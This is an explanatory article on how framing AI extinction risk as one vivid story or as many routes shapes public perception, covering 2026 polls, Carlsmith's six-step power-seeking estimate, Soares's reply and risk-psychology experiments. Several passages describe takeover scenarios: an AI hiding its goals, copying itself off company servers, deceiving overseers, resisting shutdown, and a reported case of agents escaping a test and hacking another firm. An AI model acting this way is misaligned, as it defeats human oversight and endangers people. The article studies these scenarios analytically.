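# How resting a risk debate on one vivid scenario changes what the public believes about the danger

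## What does it mean to rest a debate about danger on one scenario?

Single-scenario framing presents a danger mainly through one specific story of how it would happen, while multiple-route framing presents the same danger as something that could happen in several ways. The distinction belongs to the psychology of risk perception, which studies how people judge hazards, and it applies to anything that can go wrong in more than one way, such as a nuclear plant or a new drug. It has become an issue in the debate over artificial intelligence, where some researchers and company heads warn that advanced systems could kill much or all of humanity.

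A single-scenario warning tells one story. For example, a company might build an AI system that does AI research better than its engineers do. The system hides its goals, copies itself onto computers outside the company, pays people to do its physical work and eventually releases an untreatable virus. A multiple-route warning lists separate ways disaster could happen. Terrorists could use AI to design a pathogen, or hackers could use it to bring down power grids. Armies could hand it decisions and then have no time to correct a mistake, or an autonomous system could resist shutdown. The same person could write both warnings and give the same odds of disaster in each.

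Two well-known works tell a story. *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, follows a fictional AI company roughly month by month until humans lose control of its systems. The other is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Ball identifies them in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* as the founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The middle part of their book tells how a fictional system called Sable escapes and wipes out humanity.

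Neither *AI 2027* nor Yudkowsky and Soares's book says that the danger depends on its particular chain of events. *AI 2027* presents its story as a best guess, which is a stronger claim than presenting it as an example, but it also has two endings, and humanity survives in one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares claim less for their story. They titled that part of the book "One Extinction Scenario", and they argue that the end point is much easier to predict than the path to it. A debate can still come to rest on one scenario if the story is the part that readers remember and critics attack.

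Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* treats "doom" as a "catch-all for several paths to catastrophe". The article names people who use AI to build biological weapons or cripple infrastructure, autonomous systems that deceive their overseers, and AI that improves AI faster than anyone can follow. An extra path can never lower the total probability of catastrophe, but what people conclude when they read about it is a separate, psychological question.

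### Two senses of "anchoring"

People sometimes say that a debate has become anchored on a scenario, meaning loosely that everyone keeps returning to one story, even people who think it absurd.

In psychology the word refers more narrowly to the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have already seen. In a classic experiment described in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. Although the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations, the median estimate was 25 among people who had seen the 10 and 45 among people who had seen the 65.

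Public warnings about AI often include both a story and a number. The story can dominate a debate and the number can shift people's estimates of the risk, each without the other, so it is hard to measure the effect of either when they appear together. If someone hears a frightening story along with "a 10% chance" and later puts the risk at 12%, the number alone might explain their answer.

### What counts as perceived risk

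Perceived risk is what people think and feel about a danger. Researchers and pollsters measure it in three main ways: judged probability (how likely a person thinks an event is), worry, and support for action. These measure different things, so one can be high while the others are low. For example, a person can think an asteroid strike is very unlikely and not worry about it, but still want the government to pay for telescopes to look for asteroids.

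Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered US voters from late May and early June 2026. Of these voters, 27% called it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, 6% put AI among their top two political issues, and 25% called extinction likely without ranking AI in their top two. Jain attributes this to the danger staying theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. That may be right, but a top-two ranking is also a demanding test, because a voter can care about AI and still care more about two other issues.

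Many people evidently want AI regulated for reasons other than fear of extinction. When YouGov (2026) surveyed 1,099 US adult citizens that spring, 75% wanted AI more regulated, but only 45% were very or somewhat concerned that it would end the human race. In the same survey, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes, the faked video and audio that AI makes easy to produce.

The word "concerned" can reflect how likely people think a danger is or how bad they think it would be. Suppose two people both put the chance of extinction at 1%. One says "very concerned" because the outcome would be so terrible, and the other says "not very concerned" because 1% is small. Both answers are sensible, but nobody could work out the 1% estimate from them.

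### Two rival predictions

One explanation for why framing changes perceived risk is that an event feels more possible when it is easy to picture. "A system escapes from a laboratory" is easier to picture than "loss of oversight in critical infrastructure" because it has a place and a sequence of events. On this view, a vivid scenario raises judged risk, while a list of abstract failures has little effect.

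The other prediction starts from doubt. People judge the danger by the story they have heard, and every detail in a story is something to disbelieve. Could a program really copy itself unnoticed? Who would make the virus for it? A reader who finds one step silly may throw out the whole danger along with it and never think about the routes the story left out. Here the vivid scenario lowers judged risk by making the danger look as narrow and as doubtful as the plot, whereas a reader who crosses one item off a list still has the rest. (Lists may have a weakness too, if a feeble item drags down the strong ones beside it.)

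These predictions conflict less than they seem to. A film-like story could make people more worried but less inclined to call the event probable. It could also frighten those who already half believe it and put off sceptics. Neither prediction depends on how large the danger really is.

### Where American opinion stood in late 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. In a post on X, he accused Anthropic and his former employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on aligning AI systems with human intentions, publicly backed it and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before. Nolan (2026)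 points out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff who still worked at Anthropic endorsed the warning.

These widely quoted statements fit neither framing neatly because they gave an outcome, a number and a broad cause (the race to build AI that improves itself) but left journalists and readers to fill in the chain of events. Ball objects to the episode on different grounds. He argues that the real dispute is about "the framing", not the probabilities, by which he means that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate. His objection is about who describes the danger more than how many scenarios they describe.

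Within days, the London firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico, on 13–15 September. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate, a total of 63%. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). While 48% said that AI was "good enough" and that development should pause, 31% wanted it to continue. About half believed that the AI leaders giving such warnings were sincere, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

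Other surveys that autumn point the same way, each with its own question:

- In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted to slow development, but not to stop it.
- In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".
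- In October Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported that 64% held the view in their title. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control.

Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm or about autonomous AI agents doing harm themselves. Of those polled, 52% chose humans and 33% chose AI agents. The escape story is about autonomous agents, so a debate that rests on it alone leaves out the threat that worries more Americans.

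The figures of 27% in June, 63% in mid-September and 73% at the end of that month don't establish a surge, because the three poll questions were too different to compare. In June, 27% said extinction was *likely*. Politico's 63% includes everyone who saw at least a "moderate" risk, which might mean 2% to one respondent and 40% to another. Quinnipiac's 73% only had to be concerned about something that could *potentially* threaten survival, which is a very low bar.

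A question that YouGov has repeated since 2023 is better evidence of change over time. It asks people how concerned they are, if at all, that AI will "cause the end of the human race". In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 US adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November (YouGov, 2023), 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June 2025 (YouGov, 2025), and 45% in spring 2026. After three years of very fast progress in AI, concern about extinction was almost the same as at the start.

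The overall share of people who are concerned has stayed flat, but liberals and conservatives have diverged. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023, compared with 61% and 44% more recently. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a similar divide in a survey of 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The gap was smaller in the Politico poll, where 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Donald Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity.

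When YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology" would end the human race, 41% of respondents were concerned, compared with 45% in a separate sample asked about AI alone. The gap is small and could easily be due to chance. Still, AI is a technology, so logically there should have been more concern about the broader possibility, and YouGov did not find that.

### Why the polls cannot identify a cause

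None of this shows how the September warnings affected public opinion, let alone how one way of phrasing them did, because too much happened at once. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) mentions the warnings alongside worries about jobs and cybersecurity. It also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that over the summer its AI agents escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. That incident resembles the opening of the standard escape story, so a person who found the story more believable in September may have been responding either to the way researchers told it or to news of the incident.

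Fear for jobs had been growing for much longer. The share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, according to Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In May, CBS News (2026) found that 65% expected fewer jobs. Semafor reported on Bentley University and Gallup polling from before Coxon's resignation, in which nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Axios also lists power bills and data centers among the earlier grievances.

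It isn't clear that general attitudes toward AI moved much in September. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change no larger than the poll's 3-point margin of error. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed since March.

The same problem affects earlier shifts. YouGov's extinction figure rose six points between March and June 2025, and *AI 2027* came out in between. But the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on society also rose over those months, from 40% to 47%, and a long online scenario is a poor explanation for that. In Britain, YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) described a jump in the number of people who saw AI as a top threat to human survival. That jump came in the year when ChatGPT caught the public's attention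 and senior figures in the field signed a statement about extinction.

Comparing people who followed the warnings with people who missed them would not help either. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed news of AI companies' calls for slower development and more oversight. Those people probably differed from the other 31% before September, in their politics or in how much they already worried about AI. To isolate the effect of a framing, a researcher has to randomly assign people to read either the single story or the list, keep any stated odds the same in both, and then ask everyone the same questions. An opinion poll cannot assign readers at random, but some experiments with AI warnings do.

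## How does the number of routes to disaster change its probability?

An experiment can show that a list of routes to disaster leads readers to give higher odds of disaster than a single story does. It can't show which group of readers is closer to the truth, because nobody knows the true odds of an AI catastrophe. But probability theory sets rules for how the odds of a whole relate to the odds of its parts, and people's answers can break those rules whatever the true odds are.

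### Routes and steps

An argument for a danger is disjunctive if any one of several routes would be enough to cause it, and conjunctive if every one of several steps must happen. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, explains that a disaster with several routes is at least as likely as its most likely route, while one that requires several steps is at most as likely as its least likely step.

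Suppose that a disaster has five routes and each has a 5% chance. The chance that at least one of them occurs depends on how they relate to each other:

- If no two of them can occur together, the chances simply add up to 25%.
- If they are independent, meaning that one route makes the others neither more nor less likely, each has a 95% chance of not occurring. The chance that none of the five occurs is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 77%. That leaves about 23%.
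- If they always occur together, the answer is 5%, the same as for one route.

Now suppose that a disaster needs six independent steps and each has an 80% chance. Multiplying 0.8 by itself six times gives about 26%. Every step looks like a good bet, yet the chain as a whole will probably break. (People often miss this and rate a detailed story as more probable than a vaguer claim that includes it, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.)

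Steps can depend on each other too. If the six steps always held or failed together, the chance of all six holding would be 80%. Forecasters account for this dependence by estimating how likely each step is *given that the earlier ones have held*. Multiplying those conditional chances gives the right total whether or not the steps are independent. But to estimate the later ones, people have to imagine that several unlikely things have already happened.

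### Shared causes

The chance that at least one route leads to disaster depends heavily on whether the routes are independent. The dangers in a typical multiple-route warning, such as AI-designed pathogens and systems that resist shutdown, all become more likely if companies rush out very capable AI with weak safeguards. Suppose that there is a 10% chance of such a rush, that each of five routes then has a 50% chance, and that none can happen otherwise. Each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is just under 10%, rather than the 23% it would be if the routes were independent.

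The more routes to disaster there are, the more it matters whether they are independent or share a cause. Twenty independent routes at 5% each would give a 64% chance of disaster. If all twenty require the same cause, which has a 10% chance of occurring, the total cannot exceed 10%, however many such routes are added.

Dependence between routes can also raise the total probability. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay whose author has posts at OpenAI and Harvard, points out that a measure against one danger may increase another. If a government limits the best models to a few trusted users, terrorists have a harder time, but those few users gain power over everyone else. Routes that trade off like this rarely occur together, so the total moves towards the simple sum. In the example with five routes, though, trade-offs can raise the total from 23% to at most 25%,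 while shared causes can lower it to as low as 5%. Someone who wrongly assumes independence will therefore usually overstate the danger.

### Carlsmith's six steps

People have disputed since at least 2021 whether AI danger is a matter of many routes or of many steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) examined one specific worry, that AI systems will seek power for themselves and permanently take it from humanity by 2070. He broke it into six steps and gave his own rough probability for each, assuming the earlier steps had held.

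| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
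| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power to them | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. He had always treated the number as uncertain. When he put low and high values into the same six steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

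He also called his figure a lower bound, even for this one worry, because a catastrophe could happen without all six steps. Someone might build such a system out of scientific curiosity, for example, with no strong incentive. He would have added a percentage point or two for cases like that. He also left out dangers that don't involve power-seeking AI, such as people using AI to seize power themselves, so the 5% isn't an estimate of the total risk from AI.

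The number of steps in an argument can distort the estimate. Many people hesitate to give any claim about the future more than 90%. If no step gets more than that, a six-step argument can't get above 53%, and a ten-step version can't get above 35%. Yudkowsky calls this error the "multiple stage fallacy". As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He admitted that this was weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in six steps. He also noted that a short argument has the opposite problem, since it can hide steps that are necessary.

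### Soares's reply

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought the number "much too low". He posted *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* in 2022 under the name So8res. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do any intellectual work that people can. Leaving deliberate misuse aside, Soares put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes at over 90%.

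He argued that survival is a narrow target, in reply to people who told him he seemed to think of catastrophe that way. In his view, disaster follows if any one of several things goes wrong. The world has to allow enough time and contain a workable plan. Researchers have to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, before anyone deploys a dangerous system. The first company able to build such a system has to tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs and keep its technology from leaking. The same multiplication that Carlsmith used now lowers the chance of survival: if six things must go right and each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 26% chance of surviving.

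Soares anticipated the objection that he was making Carlsmith's supposed mistake in reverse. He accepted that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that the odds of survival are therefore better than the product of the separate odds. He also conceded that listing more problems can't push the odds of survival below the chance that he is wrong about that competence. He thinks that chance is small, and cites the US government's early response to COVID-19. His confidence therefore comes mostly from one pessimistic judgment about institutions, and much less from the length of his list.

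A commenter called titotal pointed out that the conclusion depends on a misaligned AI succeeding in defeating humanity, but the list omits this premise. The premise is close to Carlsmith's fifth step, which he put at only 40%. If that figure is right, ruin can't be more than 40% likely, however many other things go wrong. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, answered that human intelligence is poor compared with what machines could reach. He cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that overtook 2,500 years of human thinking about Go after about 72 hours of playing against itself. Bensinger did not claim that this proved the point for science and engineering. It doesn't, because an AI trying to take over the world can't test every idea instantly, as a Go program can.

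MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the institute that Soares heads, defends a related step better. It argues that an AI could quickly outperform humans in science with any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability. Having several sufficient routes makes this single step in the chain more probable than it looks.

### Counting the ways to survive

If disaster requires six steps, preventing any one of them is enough to avoid it, so the same argument can be restated as six routes to survival. Carlsmith included such a version in his appendix, and it gave roughly a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe. The wording may still sway people. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* argues that Carlsmith's way of dividing the problem may bias him and his readers towards low estimates, because it focuses on how humanity might avoid a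 catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely.

Beyond the difference in wording, however, people disagree about whether safeguards can substitute for one another. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban the research. If powerful AI arrives, its goals could keep it from destroying humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable systems with destructive goals. Humanity would be destroyed only if all four routes to survival failed.

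They estimate how likely each safeguard is to fail if the previous ones already have, then multiply those probabilities. Someone who gives each of four safeguards a 50% chance of working gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. Soares thinks everything has to go right, so four conditions at 50% each would mean a 94% chance of destruction. The number of conditions and the odds on each are the same in both cases, so nearly all of the gap comes from whether one success is enough. Soares does allow some substitution between conditions. For example, a very good technical solution might make up for a badly run company.

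Small disagreements about each safeguard also grow quickly. At 90% each, the chance of destruction is one in ten thousand, and at 10% each it is 66%. Cappelen and colleagues think the optimistic end is unreasonable and the true risk at least 5%. Suppose, they argue, that there is an 80% chance that AI never becomes extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, an optimist must still believe that good goals or good oversight would save humanity at least 75% of the time. (They have the next few thousand years in mind and count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as destruction, so their figures are not comparable with Carlsmith's.)

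They say that stories of destruction invite critics to call them speculative, and that asking for survival stories puts the burden on the sceptics. This is a useful challenge, because "it will be fine" is also a prediction. But the model assumes that extremely powerful AI will destroy humanity unless something prevents it, and many sceptics reject that premise. Counting four survival stories is also a choice. There might be other ways to survive, as the paper accepts, and a fifth with a 50% chance would cut the estimated risk of destruction from 6.25% to about 3%. People can lower their estimate of a risk by thinking of more safeguards as easily as they can raise it by thinking of more routes to disaster.

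### Many routes or many versions of one?

Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues for describing several routes to disaster. Sotala observed that most discussion followed one plot, in which researchers build an AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He argued against relying on this plot because people who concentrate on one scenario are more likely to miss others, and because critics can attack its "burdensome details", the specific claims that each make the whole story less probable. He thought these critics were right about the details.

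He answered by looking for alternatives at each point in the plot. An AI could be good enough at manipulation, hacking or biological warfare without being superintelligent in every way. It might not have to escape, because its owners might release it for profit or terrorism, or out of moral conviction, trust or desperation. Or it might officially remain an adviser to a company whose managers no longer dare to ignore its advice. If it fears that a rival AI will move first, it may act despite poor odds of winning and still kill millions of people.

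A chain of events leading to disaster is more likely when each step can happen in several ways. If "the AI gets free" could happen in five independent ways, each with a 20% chance, the step has a 67% chance. With three options at each of four steps, a writer could also produce 81 plots. But every plot still needs an AI that is both dangerous and out of control, so they are not 81 separate chances of disaster, and anyone who doubts that such an AI will exist will doubt them all.

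The chance of disaster also grows when a risk is repeated over time. If one AI project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten independent projects will. But the projects may not be independent, because companies copy each other's methods and so may share the same flaw or the same fix. Experience with the first projects could also make the later ones safer.

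### When no single route is enough

This section has so far assumed that each route could cause a disaster on its own. That assumption doesn't fit the "accumulative" risk described in Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" risk, an abrupt catastrophe such as a takeover by a superintelligent system.

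Her example takes place in 2040. AI-made propaganda has ruined public debate, household devices are open to hackers, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. None of these problems would have ended civilisation alone, but then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments can't coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

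The probability of disaster depends on how often these problems coincide and how much each one worsens the rest, and nobody has good numbers for either. Adding up each problem's separate chance of destroying humanity would be wrong because it ignores these interactions. Mass surveillance, for example, might be very likely, but the chance that it alone wipes out civilisation is close to nil. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. That explains why a collapse could be fast and global, but not why it would be permanent, which is harder to establish. Her scenario is also a single story with many burdensome details of its own.

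The essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* reaches a similar view by listing several dangers: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and a global shift towards authoritarian states. It notes that these overlap. The last item is a "hot mess", a mixture of partial failures with no single cause, like the combination of pressures that led to the First World War. The author guesses that if AI turns out badly, this is how it will happen. The other items are alternative routes to disaster, while the hot mess combines several dangers. Most real disasters probably involve both alternative routes and combined dangers.

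### When a list counts one worry several times

Some critics would drop the calculations altogether. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that such probability estimates were very common. They argue that the numbers make speculation seem precise and authoritative, while almost none of the papers discuss practical conditions such as chips, investment and politics. This is a fair complaint about a bare "5%", but less fair to Carlsmith, who published a range from 1% to 40% and called his own estimates unstable. Leaving out the numbers doesn't solve the problem either, because a list of frightening possibilities without odds still suggests that their combined probability is significant.

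The combined probability of several routes to disaster depends first on how plausible each one is alone. Five routes with a chance of one in ten thousand each can't total more than one in two thousand. Far-fetched routes add almost nothing to the real probability, but listing them can still raise readers' estimates, which tend to rise when someone names the parts of a danger separately. Psychologists describe this tendency in support theory.

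How much each additional route raises the probability of disaster also depends on how much the routes overlap. One can check for overlap by supposing that one route is impossible and asking whether the others now seem less likely. If terrorists could never design a pathogen with AI, an army's automated systems could still start a war by mistake. But if AI systems never pursued goals that their makers didn't intend, "AI deceives its overseers", "AI copies itself to other computers" and "AI resists shutdown" would all become much less likely, because they describe the same worry or are steps in the same scenario. AI that improves AI too fast for anyone to follow, which is on the Axios list of paths to catastrophe, is a subtler case. It is hardly a separate path, but it makes the others more likely.

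When the routes to disaster are independent, a list of them is good evidence that refuting one doesn't eliminate the danger. Someone who accepts five independent routes at 5% each, and then rules one out completely, should lower the total only from 23% to 19%. To make this argument honestly, a writer has to defend each route on its own merits and say which ones share a cause. Otherwise a reader who accepts all five can't tell whether the total should be 5% or 25%.

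## Why can a vivid scenario make a danger seem more likely?

When people hear about a danger, they usually judge its likelihood by how easily they can think of it happening, and few multiply probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this shortcut "availability", which means judging how common or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. It usually works, because common things are easier to remember than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes examples easy to think of.

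In one experiment, 152 people judged whether each of five letters, including K, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters. It is easier to recall words that start with K, like "king", than words with K in third place, like "make". Paying people for accurate answers did not help.

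Many dangers have no examples to count. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people then try to make up a story leading from the present to the event, and judge the event probable if many stories come to mind or if one is especially compelling. On this account, either a list of scenarios or a single vivid one could make a danger seem more likely. They also thought that a compelling scenario makes it harder to think of others, especially ones that end differently. This part of their paper was speculation, since their experiments used questions whose right answers could be found by counting.

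### Tornadoes, asthma and the newspapers

The best-known evidence that availability distorts judgments of danger is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In Oregon, the researchers showed 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, pairs of causes of death and asked which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members chose strokes.

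Another 74 students estimated the yearly number of deaths from each of 41 causes. The researchers gave some of them a starting figure of 50,000 deaths from motor vehicle accidents, and gave the others 1,000 deaths from electrocution. Those who saw the larger figure gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes, which looks like anchoring. Their average estimates (geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge guesses) included these:

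| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |

The students generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, including homicide. But they also gave dramatic causes of death higher estimates than less dramatic ones. Homicide killed about half as many people as diabetes, yet the students' estimate for homicide was four times their estimate for diabetes.

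Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the news distorted people's estimates of different causes of death. In 184 days of the local paper, they found reports of 278 deaths by homicide, 29 by suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide killed more people than homicide. It seemed obvious that people overestimated how common dramatic deaths were because they remembered reading about them, and this explanation became a standard example of availability.

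Later evidence gives little support to the idea that media coverage makes people overestimate dramatic causes of death. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) reanalysed the 1978 American data together with two later studies, of 45 people in Germany and 85 in Switzerland. The media overreported dramatic causes in all three countries, but only the American estimates showed a matching distortion. The two later studies gave moderate evidence that there was none. Across the three studies, people's estimates followed the deaths they could recall among people they knew, and media coverage explained little beyond that.

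Pachur does not reject availability, since people may well judge by the examples they remember but give less weight to ones they know only from the media. He compared the rank order of the causes, which can miss finer distortions, and he leaves open whether news coverage makes people more worried. It is also unclear how far his result applies to AI. Someone judging how common homicide is can compare the news with what has happened to people they know, but nobody knows anyone who died in an AI takeover, so people have only stories and news reports to rely on.

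### What happens when people imagine an event

Experiments on imagination test the idea more directly, because the researcher decides what each person pictures. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined Ford winning did.

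In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but they did not predict a better record of wins and losses. These predictions fit together poorly, since a team earns the invitation by winning. Carroll also had some students explain why the imagined event might happen, but this made no further difference in either experiment.

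Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) moved from elections to events that could happen to the participants themselves. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, a reprint of a 1985 paper) reports that people who imagined being arrested for a crime or winning a contest came to believe more strongly that it could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it. The cable result has the strength of covering what people did as well as what they said, but it is weaker evidence about probability than the arrest result, because imagining good television may simply make people want it.

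Repetition may strengthen the effect. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 people rated the future events they had imagined more often as more plausible (an average of 2.93 versus 2.60) and more detailed than those they had imagined less often. A public debate that keeps returning to one story might also make that story seem more plausible, although hearing a story again takes less effort than imagining it.

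Feelings probably matter as well as how easily people can picture a danger. In an experiment in *The Affective Bases of Risk Perception*, 105 volunteers read about risky situations, such as ignoring persistent medical problems. Half imagined and wrote down three bad consequences of each, while the others did simple sums. The researchers concluded that negative feelings and stress connect mental images to perceived risk. *Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* also summarises research in which people with more vivid images of a risk judged it to be higher, and stress helped to explain why. A frightening scene could therefore raise perceived risk by upsetting people, even if it was no easier to picture than a dull one.

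Not every experiment finds an effect. Bø and Wolff (2020), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, published their plan in advance and then randomly divided 170 psychology students in Norway into two groups. One group imagined specific episodes from their own future, such as driving on a flooded road or bathing in a lake full of dangerous bacteria. The other group thought in general terms about how floods and extreme temperatures might become more frequent. On a seven-point scale, the students who imagined being caught in floods rated the risk to themselves at 4.75, and those who thought about floods abstractly rated it at 4.89. For climate change as a whole, the ratings were 6.46 and 6.56. Neither difference was statistically significant.

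This result is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Ratings above 6 on a seven-point scale leave little room for an increase. The groups also gave only slightly different ratings of how vivid their thoughts were (5.51 and 5.17). Most importantly, the students were asked how risky it would be *if* they experienced more floods, which is about how bad floods are and hardly at all about how likely they are. Bø and Wolff mention an earlier experiment on environmental dangers that did measure judged probability and found an effect.

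In a pilot study of tourists in Bergen, people who found the consequences of climate change easier to imagine also thought them more probable, with a correlation of 0.44. (A correlation of 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.) That fits the theory that a danger seems more likely when it is easier to imagine, but the same correlation would appear if people find it easier to imagine what they already expect.

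### When a story beats the event it contains

In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman tested for the conjunction fallacy among 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress. According to the essay *Conjunction Fallacy*, each analyst saw only one of two statements. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two powers would suspend relations.

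The analysts who read about Poland gave higher probabilities. This violates what *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls the conjunction rule, because an invasion and a suspension of relations together can't be more likely than a suspension alone. The invasion probably made the suspension easier to believe by supplying a cause, which the suspension seemed to lack on its own.

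Readers of *Burdensome Details* (Yudkowsky, 2007) raised a good objection in the comments. No analyst saw both statements, so none of them contradicted themselves. Nick Tarleton suggested that the first group may never have thought of Poland. If an invasion was a realistic way for relations to collapse, the second group learned something useful from the question, and a higher estimate was reasonable. Another commenter replied that Tversky and Kahneman had mentioned this possibility, and that even so, either the first group's estimate was too low or the second group's was too high.

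A reader who can't see how software could physically hurt anyone may learn from a story that an AI could hire people to act for it. If the reader then thinks the danger is more likely, that may be bias, but it may also be a sensible response to a new argument.

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist and longtime critic of Tversky and Kahneman, objects on other grounds. He argues that many such errors disappear when questions ask about frequencies instead of probabilities, such as how many people out of 100 fit a description (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). His objection matters less for a danger like human extinction, which can happen only once and is hard to describe as a frequency.

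The forecasting result shows that detail can raise the judged probability of a story, but not that it raises the judged probability of the whole danger. Nobody asked the analysts who had read about Poland how likely relations were to end for any reason. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and another, who has read a detailed escape story, gives that story a 4% chance. Logically, the second person should give AI catastrophe of any kind at least a 4% chance. But people who ignore the conjunction rule in one question may ignore it in the next, and readers can also focus so much on the story that they neglect other ways the danger could occur.

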